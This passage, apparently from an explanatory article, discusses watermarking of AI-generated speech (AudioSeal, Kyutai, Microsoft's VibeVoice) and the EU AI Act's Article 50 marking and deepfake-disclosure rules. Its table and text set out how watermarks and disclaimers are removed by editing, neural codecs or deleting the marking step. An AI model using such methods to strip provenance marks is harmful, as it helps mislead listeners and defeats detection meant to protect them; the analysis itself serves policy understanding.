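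AudioSeal's detector gives a separate result for each audio sample in a recording, and there are thousands of samples per second. If somebody inserts two seconds of cloned speech into a genuine half-hour interview, the detector can mark those two seconds. A detector that gave one result for the whole file might miss them.

This works well while the person making the recording cooperates. With an open-weight model, that person also controls the program.

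| What the user does | Spoken disclaimer | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the file unchanged | Remains | Remains |
| Cuts out the disclaimer with an audio editor | Gone | Usually remains in the rest |
| Compresses the audio for a messaging app | Remains | Often remains, depending on the system |
| Passes the audio through a neural codec | Remains | Gone in Kyutai's early tests |
| Deletes the marking step from the code | Gone | Gone |

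(The last row assumes that the program adds both marks after the model has produced the speech.)

Kyutai gave up on watermarks for its 2025 model partly because users of open-source models can easily switch watermarking off, as it explained on the download page, *tts 1.6b en fr*. It had also run marked speech through Mimi, a neural codec that compresses speech into a compact code and then rebuilds it. In its early experiments, this removed every watermark used by existing speech generators. The result is unsurprising, because a codec keeps what is needed to make the speech sound the same, and an inaudible watermark isn't needed for that.

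Microsoft kept its watermark and disclaimer in the December model and forbade users to disable them. These safeguards can still help when someone misleads people by accident. For example, if a teacher makes a fake interview with a historical figure for a class and a pupil posts a clip of it, a social network that checks for the watermark can label the clip. But the network should not treat a recording without the watermark as genuine, because anyone who wants to deceive people has a reason to remove it.

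A watermark would protect the student's parents even less. Even if the scammer left it in, somebody would have to run the right detector during the call, which phone companies do not normally do.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form so that others can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The article also requires people and organisations that use such systems professionally to disclose that any deepfakes they make are artificial. Deepfakes include audio that falsely appears to be a real person speaking. For an obviously artistic or satirical work, a disclosure that does not spoil the work is enough.

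The Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other requirements, but not from Article 50. A developer therefore can't avoid the marking rule by choosing the MIT licence. It is less clear how the rule applies to someone who publishes only the weights, because Article 50 refers to AI systems, and weights arguably become a system only when somebody adds the software to run them. In that case the duty would fall on a company that built a podcast service with VibeVoice, and the company would want to know whether Microsoft's watermark satisfies the rule.

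Businesses already face this question with hosted models. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a post on Google's developer forum, the operator of a small European game asked whether Google marks the text its models generate for the game. The operator understood from the European Commission's 2026 guidelines that a business could rely on the model provider's marking, but could not find a definite statement that Google marked this service's output. A company using downloaded weights can at least inspect the code to see whether it adds a mark.

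Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market until 2 February 2027 to add machine-readable marks. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2026 instead. The extension covers only the marking duty, so the duty to disclose deepfakes still applies from August.

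These rules give Microsoft's watermark a practical use that it lacked in 2025, because a company with customers in Europe could break the law by removing it. The rules would probably do little to deter a swindler, who is already committing fraud.
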